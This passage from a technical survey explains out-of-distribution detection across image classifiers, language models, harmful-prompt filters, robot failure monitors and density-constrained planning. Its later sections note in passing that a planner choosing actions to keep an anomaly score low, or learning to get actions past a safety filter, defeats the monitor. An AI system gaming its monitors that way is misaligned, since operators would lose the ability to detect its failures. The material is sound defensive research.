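| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

SSB-hard and NINCO contain classes chosen to be hard to distinguish from ImageNet's. The gains on near-OOD data are large. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, most pixel-based detectors score between 0.5 and 0.6, while a single Gaussian over learned features reaches 0.970. Differences in blur don't explain the results on the small collections, because the researchers shrank all of those images to the same size before enlarging them. Detection of house numbers got slightly worse with size but was nearly perfect throughout.

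The choice of detector also mattered less as the networks grew. On the two ImageNet-200 tasks, the average gap between the Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED fell from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports a similar result for generated text. It ranked generators by how far their output lay from real text, using four distance measures and five embedding networks. For a given network, the four measures gave almost identical rankings, with an average correlation of 0.970, but changing the network substantially changed where several generators ranked.

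The scaling study does not report whether DINOv3's pretraining data included the OOD images or others like them. "OOD" in these experiments means outside the collection used to fit the detector, but DINOv3 was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images and may have learned to represent the OOD images well. Li and colleagues found that this kind of overlap can matter. Among 54 image classifiers, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, a test set drawn from ImageNet-21K, than similar models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. They scored images by the classifier's confidence rather than by a density, but better features would help both methods.

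The three DINOv3 sizes share the same pretraining data, so differences in data can't explain why the larger models score better. But overlap with that data could raise the scores at every size, and larger networks may retain more of what they trained on. The AUROC of 0.970 is therefore good evidence that the detector can flag images outside its assigned task when the pretraining data included similar ones, but much weaker evidence that it can flag objects that were also absent from the pretraining data.

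### Worse density models that detect better

In the CIFAR experiments, a more accurate density over fixed features improved detection, as it presumably should. But in the ImageNet experiment, Li and colleagues improved detection by using a cruder covariance matrix, even though it lowered the likelihoods. They moved the fitted matrix toward the identity matrix, which treats all directions as independent and equally variable.

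Suppose in-distribution features have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An ordinary image that deviates by 0.3 in the narrow direction adds $(0.3/0.1)^2=9$ to the squared distance. An image of a new class that deviates by 6 in the wide direction adds only $(6/3)^2=4$, so the fitted Gaussian ranks the ordinary image as more anomalous. Replacing the fitted covariance with the identity matrix changes the contributions to 0.09 and 36, which corrects the ranking. If new classes differed mainly in the narrow direction, the identity matrix would make detection worse.

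The in-distribution data can't reveal which feature directions will matter for detection, and a second experiment by the same group shows how much the choice affects the results. Using four classifiers trained on ImageNet, they found the main directions of variation in the in-distribution and OOD features combined, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but it requires examples of the OOD data. The selection also failed to transfer to other OOD datasets. With one of the networks, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals.

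Some errors remained even with the right directions. The researchers trained a linear classifier on labeled features from both ImageNet and the OOD collection to estimate the best result any detector could get from those features. With the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million images, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still below 0.95. They call the remaining errors irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better. No ordinary detector came close to the linear classifier, and the gap persisted as the networks grew.

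### Why perplexity is a weak signal for text

Language models come with a likelihood, which researchers usually report as perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big),$$

the exponential of the average surprise per token. A model that always hesitated between 20 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 20. Averaging removes the effect of length, which caused the extreme reversal on newsgroup posts, but it doesn't separate unfamiliar text from text that is merely hard to predict. A cliché has low perplexity on any subject.

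Models that turn one text into another pose a further problem because detectors often score the model's own output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to summarize BBC articles that often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN. A stock sentence like this is probably easy to predict, so a useless answer to an unfamiliar input can have low perplexity.

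Their alternative is a distance between embeddings. They average the model's final internal vectors over all the tokens of a text, fit a Gaussian to these averages for 10,000 in-distribution examples, and calculate the Mahalanobis distance. A refined version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general web text, which makes it a likelihood ratio in feature space. For generated summaries, the AUROCs were:

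| OOD data | Perplexity | Distance | Distance minus background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

For a translation model, neither perplexity nor the distances reliably detected legal texts, and subtracting the background lowered the AUROC to 0.355. The legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so their embeddings may have resembled those of the training data.

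Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated the summarization test in *AP-OOD*. Perplexity again did badly on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, at 0.417, but the embedding distance for generated summaries reached only 0.627, far below the 0.944 in the original test. The embedding method is evidently sensitive to details of the setup.

They also identify a weakness in averaging over tokens. In their example, every in-distribution text has one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while every OOD text has one near $(-1,1)$ and one near $(1,-1)$. Both kinds of text average to about $(0,0)$, so no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD therefore learns a direction $w$ and gives more weight to tokens that point along it. If $Z$ is the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, the weighted average is

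$$Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w).$$

The softmax turns the tokens' alignments with $w$ into positive weights that add up to 1. With $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the token at $(1,1)$ gets 98% of the weight in an in-distribution text, and the weighted average's alignment with $w$ is about 1.93. In an OOD text, both tokens' alignments are 0, and so is their average's. Setting $\beta=0$ restores equal weights and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

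AP-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.975 on CNN and Daily Mail when applied to the input articles, compared with 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution articles, it missed 5% of OOD inputs on average. For translation, it missed 70%, still fewer than the earlier methods missed.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found a strong correlation between the perplexities that the language model OLMo assigns to statements and how often their word sequences occur in OLMo's pretraining corpus. Perplexity can therefore indicate how well the pretraining data cover a text, which is different from whether the text belongs to the model's current task. For example, a web corpus may cover cooking recipes well, but a recipe is still outside the task of a news summarizer pretrained on that corpus.

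Perplexity also doesn't reliably show whether a model still works on unfamiliar data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracked a model through training. On in-distribution data, lower perplexity went with better performance (correlation −0.94). But on OOD data, the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities.

### Prompts and hidden states of current models

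The May 2026 scaling study also tested language models, averaging each model's internal vectors over a request. On CLINC150, where the detector must recognize requests outside an assistant's scope, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.791 with BERT, a model from 2018, and 0.856, 0.867 and 0.903 with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 0.903 is close to the 0.917 that a likelihood ratio achieved with a fine-tuned Llama 2, and it required no fine-tuning. Newer models did not always do better. On separating film-review sentences from other kinds of text, BERT scored 0.965 and the largest Qwen3 model 0.951.

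Such a detector can run before the model begins to answer, since the model computes these vectors anyway. ReSCOPED adds about 5 milliseconds per request, so an operator could use it to reject out-of-scope requests or send them elsewhere.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harmful prompts. Its detector, T3, learns only from safe prompts, about 40,000 of them. It embeds each prompt with three networks, measures the prompt's position relative to its nearest neighbors, and flags the prompt if the result is unusual. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

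That comparison probably overstates how well T3 recognizes harm. The safe examples were instructions to an assistant, while the harmful ones were social media posts from separate datasets, so a detector could separate the two by style alone. But style may not explain why T3 also reduced wrongful refusals by 75% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Two of T3's four neighbor statistics depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so its results don't carry over directly to prompts that arrive one at a time. People can also ask for something dangerous in ordinary words, although the researchers argue that attacks must depart from natural language.

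In one of their preliminary tests, with 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, plain distance from the mean embedding had an AUROC of 0.733, while the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the fitted covariance, had 0.944. Fitting the covariance helped here, although it hurt in the ImageNet experiment. A single Gaussian isn't always adequate for text, though. *Rainproof* (2022) found that the features of translation models form several clusters, so there may be little data near the mean.

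Researchers have also used internal vectors to predict wrong answers. This differs from OOD detection because a model can be wrong about a familiar question. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the choice of each next token as a classification and adapt OOD scores to it. They report that this detects reasoning errors well from a single answer, without extra training. However, internal vectors may add little to the signals from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined all the output-side signals available when the model answers into one detector, and found that adding internal vectors raised its AUROC by only 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

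## Using familiarity scores to monitor learned policies

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its actions. A classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect which image it receives next, but a robot acts on its mistake and so changes what it observes next. Most of the robots discussed here learned by imitating people who performed a task well, so their training data contain few examples of recovering from a bad grasp. A small error can therefore take the robot into a situation the data barely cover, where its next error is likely to be larger. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rewind-IL* that a policy in such situations often keeps producing plausible movements without making progress.

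A monitor runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when a run seems to be failing. Failures are too varied to list in advance and expensive to collect on real robots, so many monitors learn only from successful runs and treat unfamiliarity as a warning sign.

### Four questions behind one score

People often expect one score to answer four different questions:

1. Is the observation familiar? A density over camera images or their features addresses this.
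2. Is the action familiar, given the observation? This requires a model of what the demonstrators did in similar situations.
3. Is the whole trajectory familiar? A robot that picks up and puts down the same cup ten times may do nothing unusual at any single step.
4. Will the task succeed?

The operator mostly cares about the fourth question, and the other three provide only indirect evidence about it.

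A learned policy can succeed in an unfamiliar situation. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a simulation in which two mobile robots close a box. When the boxes had sizes and proportions outside the training data, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared camera features with those from familiar runs flagged all of these successful runs.

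A policy can also fail in familiar conditions, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot arm failed in 10% of its attempts to put a square nut on a peg and 23% of its attempts to assemble a tool stand, under the same conditions as in training. A detector that recognized only changed conditions would miss all of these failures.

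### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor that checks a run at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a good run has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-step run finishes without one with probability $0.99^{200}\approx0.13$, so the monitor stops about 87% of these runs. To stop only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per step.

Scores at neighboring steps usually resemble each other, so in practice false alarms cluster and affect fewer runs than this. The problem is still serious. Zheng and colleagues set their threshold from the scores of single video frames, recorded 30 times a second. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5. When 5% of frames from successful runs exceeded the threshold, balanced accuracy was 0.51. Raising the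 threshold so that only 0.1% exceeded it increased balanced accuracy to 0.95, because the lower threshold had flagged harmless jumps between stages of the task.

Conformal prediction avoids the problem by calibrating on whole runs. Xu and colleagues use a version with a threshold that changes over the course of a run:

1. Collect successful runs under familiar conditions and divide them into two groups.
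2. From the first group, calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each step $t$, and a width $w_t$ that can be larger where scores normally vary more.
3. For each run $j$ in the second group, with scores $s_j(t)$, find the largest excess over the average at any step:

$$M_j=\max_t\frac{s_j(t)-\mu_t}{w_t}.$$

4. Choose the share $\alpha$ of false alarms to tolerate. Sort the $n$ values of $M_j$ from smallest to largest, and let $h$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
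5. In a new run, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds $\mu_t+h\,w_t$.

With 99 runs in the second group and $\alpha=0.05$, $h$ is the 95th smallest value. A new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its largest excess is above $h$ with probability at most 5%. This bound covers the entire run, regardless of length, and holds for any score distribution.

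A 5% bound requires at least 19 runs in the second group, since otherwise the position in step 4 is larger than $n$. Xu and colleagues had 13 in one of their towel-folding tests, so the tightest bound they could set was 1 in 14, or about 7%.

The guarantee applies only to successful runs under familiar conditions. Even random scores would satisfy it, flagging about 5% of good runs and about 5% of equally long failing ones. If a likelihood reversal makes unfamiliar images look more normal than familiar ones, a calibrated monitor will keep its low false-alarm rate but fail to flag the unfamiliar images. Agia points out that a guarantee of catching failures would require data from failed runs.

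Successful runs under changed conditions aren't covered either. On real robots, Xu and colleagues calibrated their scores with familiar runs, then gave the robot a crumpled towel or one of a new color. Most of the scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run, even successful ones. The successful runs were often slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. This seems reasonable for a jerky robot working near people, but it changes what the monitor is supposed to detect.

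### Learning only from successful runs

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in their framework, FAIL-Detect. In simulation, robots did the peg and tool-stand tasks, moved a can, and passed a hammer between two arms. They also tested a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions in simulation, they raised the camera 10 centimeters partway through a run.

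Two of the scores, the log-density and logpZO, come from a flow over the observations. Each observation combines image features with the robot's state. logpZO maps an observation to a noise point and measures that point's squared distance from the origin. It keeps the noise term of the change-of-variables formula and drops the volume term, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Another leading score, random network distillation (RND), is the error of a network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar data. This error tends to be large on unfamiliar data, so a high score is a warning.

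LogpZO ranked among the top three scores in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation, and RND did so in 10. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, but these averages use the best score for each task, so a score chosen in advance would probably be less accurate.

STAC, an earlier method that checks whether the policy's plans are consistent, was also slower than logpZO, taking 1.45 seconds per step instead of 0.04. On the peg task, STAC's alarms came at step 352 on average, although successful runs finished by about step 151. Replacing its fixed threshold with the time-varying one moved the average alarm earlier, to step 119, so the threshold caused much of the delay.

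Average alarm times can be misleading because most studies only label whole runs as successes or failures. If a monitor raises a baseless alarm at the start of a run that later fails, the alarm counts as early detection. To address this, *FailureSpot* (2026) went through 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) proposes a metric that combines precision, recall and detection time, but without such labels it still can't identify baseless alarms in runs that later fail.

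### Adding the policy's actions

A policy that handles an unfamiliar scene well should still choose its actions with some confidence. FIPER, the method introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), therefore raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain over a short window of time. It uses RND to score the observations. For the actions, it samples many plans from the policy and estimates their entropy. Variance would be a poor measure of uncertainty because it can be high even when all the plans are good, as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

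They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, with these balanced accuracies:

| Task | logpZO | Action entropy alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

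The density-based score did well on the chair but was barely better than chance on the T-shaped block. On average, FIPER raised its alarms at 30% of the maximum run length, compared with 35% for logpZO.

FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either condition held caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. The threshold that gave FIPER its best results also lacks the whole-run guarantee. With the time-varying threshold, which has that guarantee, FIPER caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs.

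STAC, which Agia and coworkers developed, uses only the policy's actions. A robot typically plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Each time the robot plans, STAC samples many plans and measures how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed since the previous step. It adds up these changes over the run. STAC doesn't compare anything with the training data, but a policy is more likely to change its plans erratically in situations those data cover poorly.

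In the box-closing simulation, STAC caught 99% of failures and flagged only 6% of successes across familiar and unfamiliar boxes. But when the researchers created conditions in which robots mostly failed steadily, by stalling or drifting away from the task, it caught only 44%, because a robot that keeps making the same mistake is acting consistently. Adding a vision-language model that watched the video and judged the robot's progress raised the detection rate to 93% and the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. With a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and the combination caught all ten. Each method raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

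Römer and colleagues found that when a monitor adds up scores over a run, the total can mainly reflect how long the run has lasted. Failed runs usually last longer, so their totals are higher, and the alarm comes late.

Zheng and colleagues use a simpler check, the average squared difference between the new plan and the previous one. On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, its balanced accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.78 for FAIL-Detect and 0.58 for a Mahalanobis distance between image features. It caught only half the failures in towel folding, where the policy's plans were less consistent even in successful runs. The comparison may favor their method, because they used the 0.1% rate that suited it for every detector.

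### Where density scores win and lose

Density scores do worst when a robot has to perform new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The paper argues that an unseen task should not count as a failure, since these models are supposed to attempt new ones. Across four combinations of model and simulator, the AUROC of logpZO, a density score, fell from 0.797 on tasks seen in training to 0.710 on new ones. SAFE is a small classifier trained on the model's internal features from both successful and failed runs. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.814 to 0.780.

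Training a monitor on failures doesn't remove its dependence on familiar conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the SAFE classifier on a real robot with clutter, new objects and changed lighting. Adding runs with deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data raised its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For one policy, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that a monitor would score by always predicting failure. For another policy, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 from always predicting failure.

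In *RC-NF* (2026), a plain density score, the negative log-likelihood, clearly outperformed two other monitors. The score comes from a flow that is similar to Glow but models the movement of points on the relevant objects instead of pixels, conditioned on the robot's state and task. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested it in simulation on three faults: a gripper that stayed open, an object that slipped, and a robot that moved a book toward the wrong compartment. Its AUROC averaged 0.931, compared with 0.718 for FAIL-Detect's flow and 0.850 for GPT-5 judging images from the run.

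Detection depended heavily on the choice of inputs. Without the robot's state, the AUROC for the open gripper fell from 0.931 to 0.633, because the untouched object looked normal on its own. Removing the part of the network that represents the objects' shapes and relative positions reduced the AUROC for the wrong compartment from 0.968 to 0.102, a severe likelihood reversal.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, also use a negative log-likelihood, but over small patches of the camera image. Their monitor predicts each patch's features from recent images, the robot's state and its planned actions, then measures how unlikely the observed features are. It ignores changes that the robot's own movement explains, and raises an alarm only for surprises that persist along the robot's planned path. They tested it on 400 short recordings of real robots folding a towel and placing a cup on a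 rack:

| Monitor | False alarms: new object outside the path | False alarms: brief obstruction | Lasting obstructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| RND on observations and actions | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| A version of FIPER | 26% | 39% | 86% |
| PATCH | 4% | 7% | 97% |

The first row shows the usual weakness of scoring the whole observation: almost any visible change triggers an alarm. PATCH avoids this by checking only whether something is blocking the robot's path. It may miss a failed grasp because it discounts changes around the gripper.

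Both successful density scores take the robot's situation into account and leave out most of the image, so their success isn't evidence that a density over raw camera images would make a good monitor.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the robot. This is usually safe for an arm above a table, but a robot that is moving fast or carrying something heavy may need a fallback, such as a slow return to a known position. Returning to an earlier state can also help the robot finish its task. Zheng and colleagues saved checkpoints from demonstrations, such as the moment just after a successful grasp, and sent the robot back to the latest suitable one after an alarm. When a person deliberately disrupted each run, this raised the success rate from 18% to 77%.

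Where the robot backed up to affected its success more than which detector it used. With FAIL-Detect in place of the paper's own monitor, the robot still succeeded in 68% of disrupted runs. When it instead backed up only until the warning signal cleared, it succeeded in 21%, because it was still on the path that had led to the failure. Returning directly also requires that nothing is in the way.

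The right response depends on what went wrong. If a ball falls out of the gripper, RC-NF returns the arm to its starting position and lets the policy try again. If the drawer that should receive the ball has closed, trying again won't help, so a person or a language model has to change the plan. PATCH first holds the robot still, then searches for a recovery movement the robot can make itself. If there is none, it searches for another robot that can clear the obstruction, and it requests human help only if neither is available.

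Asking a person for help works only if false alarms are rare. If a policy succeeded in 900 of 1,000 runs and its monitor had FIPER's error rates, the person would receive about 91 useful alarms and 315 false ones, and might soon start to dismiss them.

A monitor that pauses the robot must also detect when it can continue. In 20 live tests with obstructions, the version of FIPER tested signaled correctly in 16, but the robot resumed correctly in only seven and completed the task in six. A vision-language model signaled correctly in 17 but took almost three seconds per judgment, and the robot completed the task in three. With PATCH, the robot completed the task in 17.

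### What silence means

A robot can fail without triggering an alarm, and the operator can't tell from the lack of an alarm how likely that is. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of successes, as STAC did with the chair. If the policy fails in 20% of runs, about 5% of the runs without an alarm are failures. If new conditions raise the policy's failure rate to 60% and the monitor works as well as before, 25% of the runs without an alarm are failures. If the monitor also catches only 44% of failures, as STAC did when robots failed steadily, that share rises to 48%.

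These figures describe completed runs. Partway through a run, the absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence of success, because the robot may still make a mistake. The studies also mostly define failure as not completing the task, so a robot that folds the towel but knocks over a glass may count as a success.

The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the system's behavior is in-distribution if the system chooses its actions to keep the anomaly score low. A planner that searches for high-density actions does this, and it may find actions whose density the model overestimates.

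## Using density to constrain planning and policy learning

A planner that maximizes a density, or has to keep it above a threshold, searches for inputs that score well, whereas a monitor scores inputs that would have arrived anyway. The planner can therefore find high-scoring inputs that would never arise by chance.

Nearly all samples from the Gaussian over 3,072 values lie in a thin shell about 55.4 from the center. Maximizing the density leads to the center, where no samples lie. A lower bound on the density doesn't exclude the center either, because a threshold that accepts 97.5% of samples accepts every point within 56.8 of it. This hardly affects a detector, since ordinary samples never come near the center. But an optimizer that makes the values as small as possible subject to that threshold will choose the center.

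Restricting the search to the shell is not enough either. When the goal is to maximize the average value, the best point in the shell sets all 3,072 values to about 1.02. This point has a typical likelihood, but its average is about 57 standard deviations above the expected value, since the average of a real sample has a standard deviation of 0.018.

The same problem affects scores that work well as alarms. The logpZO score of Xu and colleagues flags observations whose noise point lies far from the origin. A planner that minimized this score would favor observations that map to the origin itself, where familiar observations almost never land.

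### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded experience, without letting it try anything new. Many methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training moves the estimate toward

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy being learned and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The policy, in turn, learns to choose actions with high estimated value.

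The recorded data contain no evidence about actions nobody took, so the estimated values of those actions can be badly wrong, and the policy favors actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose 100 such actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. The update then passes this error back to earlier states. An online agent would try the action and discover the mistake, but an offline learner can't. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this mismatch between the policy's actions and the data the central challenge of the field.

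Early methods tried to keep the policy within the support of the data. BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning), from 2019, trains a VAE to generate actions like the recorded ones, perturbs a number of its samples slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the density directly. If $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is the density of recorded actions in state $s$, their starting condition is

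$$\log\pi_\beta(\pi(s)\mid s)>\hat\epsilon\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Enforcing this in every state is impractical, so they constrain the average over states instead, and turn that into a penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[-Q(s,\pi(s))-\lambda\log\pi_\beta(\pi(s)\mid s)\big].$$

A bound on the average log-density is much weaker than a bound in every state. If the average only has to exceed −1 and the log-density is 0 in nine states, it can fall almost to −10 in the tenth. The penalty also keeps rewarding higher density where the action is already well supported, which pulls the policy toward the most common action even when a rarer one is better.

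*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes that pull with a penalty that is constant below the threshold and zero above it. A small density error near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off, so the method estimates density with a diffusion model instead of a VAE, whose errors were considerable.

### What has replaced these constraints

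Most current methods learn a generative model of the recorded actions and use it either as the policy or to keep a separate policy close to those actions. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) describes two common versions. One samples actions from a flow trained on the data and favors those with high estimated value. The other trains a faster, one-step policy to produce high-value actions and penalizes it for departing from the data.

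*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy with a finite KL divergence from the recorded behavior stays within that behavior's support. But a KL penalty can be too strict. If the best action makes up 1% of the data, a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, even though the action is well within the support. A limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, is too loose, because some policy can satisfy it and still leave the support, however small the limit is.

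ReFORM avoids the penalty. It trains a flow to turn noise from a ball of fixed radius into recorded actions. A second flow then learns to produce noise that leads to high-value actions. A reflecting boundary keeps this noise inside the ball, so the first flow could have generated every resulting action. With the same settings on all 40 simulated tasks, ReFORM outperformed other flow-based methods with hand-tuned settings.

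The guarantee depends on the quality of the first flow. Because this flow is continuous, it can't map a ball of noise to separate groups of actions. If the recorded robots passed an obstacle on the left or on the right, the flow must also map some noise to actions in between. Random noise may almost never produce those actions, but the second flow will learn to select them if their estimated value is too high.

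### Staying in familiar states over time

An action can be common in the data and still lead somewhere the data don't cover. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, address this by scoring each action by the lowest density the system will have to pass through afterward. If $P$ is the density of state-action pairs in the data, the score is

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t\ge0}\ -\log P(s_t,a_t).$$

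For example, suppose one action has density 0.5 but leads to a state where every action has density 0.01. Another has density 0.2 and leads to states where an action with density 0.2 is always available. A threshold of 0.1 on density alone permits both, while the same threshold on the Lyapunov density model's output permits only the second.

It enforces $G(s,a)\le-\log c$. From any state-action pair that satisfies this condition, some sequence of actions keeps the density at or above $c$ forever. Planning further ahead with a plain density threshold does not guarantee this. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which the planner reaches almost zero density just beyond the horizon, even when it uses the true dynamics and density.

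The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics, a correct density and a correct $G$. A weaker bound applies to learned models, but it assumes that the log-density error is small at every point. A likelihood reversal violates that assumption by thousands of bits. The discount factor that makes training easier also weakens the bound over time. With a factor of 0.99 and no other errors, a guaranteed density of 0.1 falls to about 0.002 after 100 steps.

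The data also have to include actions that keep the system in familiar states. When an unstable system was recorded under random actions, it could remain at high density from very few states. It could do so from most of the high-density region when the data came from a controller that stabilized it. Demonstrations with few recoveries may therefore leave a planner few states from which it can stay at high density.

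A threshold that is too strict can keep a robot from doing its task. In simulation, a one-legged robot with a loose threshold exploited errors in its dynamics model and fell over. With a moderate threshold, it hopped to its goal. With a very strict one, it stayed in familiar states by standing still.

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, use a function $B$ that should be positive in familiar states and negative elsewhere. Their filter makes the smallest change to a proposed action $u$ that satisfies

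$$\dot B(x,u)+\gamma(B(x))\ge0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\gamma$ is now an increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$. The system may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly, and at the boundary $B$ may not fall at all.

A true barrier function with correct dynamics guarantees that the system never leaves the safe set. Here a neural network learns $B$, and training only encourages the conditions at sampled states, so the guarantee no longer holds. The researchers have only safe demonstrations, so they use density to create negative examples. They take actions with low density under an imitation model, predict the next state, and label it unsafe. If the imitation model wrongly gives a dangerous action high density, the resulting state is not labeled unsafe, and $B$ is not trained to exclude it. The state that follows a harmless action can also be labeled unsafe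 because no demonstrator took that action.

### Safety filters built on world models

A world model compresses camera images into a short vector, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change after each action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses these predictions to calculate how close the robot will come to a known failure even if it does its best to avoid one. If a proposed action makes failure unavoidable, a fallback policy takes over. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) adjusts actions smoothly instead of switching to a fallback policy.

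These filters depend on predictions that can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car entering a region absent from the training data. The world model wrongly predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A density over predicted latent states misses this error because the predicted state resembles the training data.

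Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. In the car simulation, with the failure region missing from the data, a density over latent states recognized 56% of unsafe states. A density over latent states and actions together recognized 87%, and disagreement recognized 95%. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one:

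| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Density prevented some failures, but most of those runs ended unfinished. Total variance had the lowest failure rate, but it also counts randomness that more data could not remove, and it stopped the robot too often.

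UNISafe's threshold, like the monitors' calibrated thresholds, limits only false alarms. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrates on unsafe actions instead, which requires labeled examples of them. Its filter accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most $\delta$. This bound makes no assumption about a density and holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier will refuse many safe actions. The method assumes that a backup policy keeps the robot safe after a refusal and that new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A planner that learned to get its actions past the filter would change that distribution and invalidate the bound.

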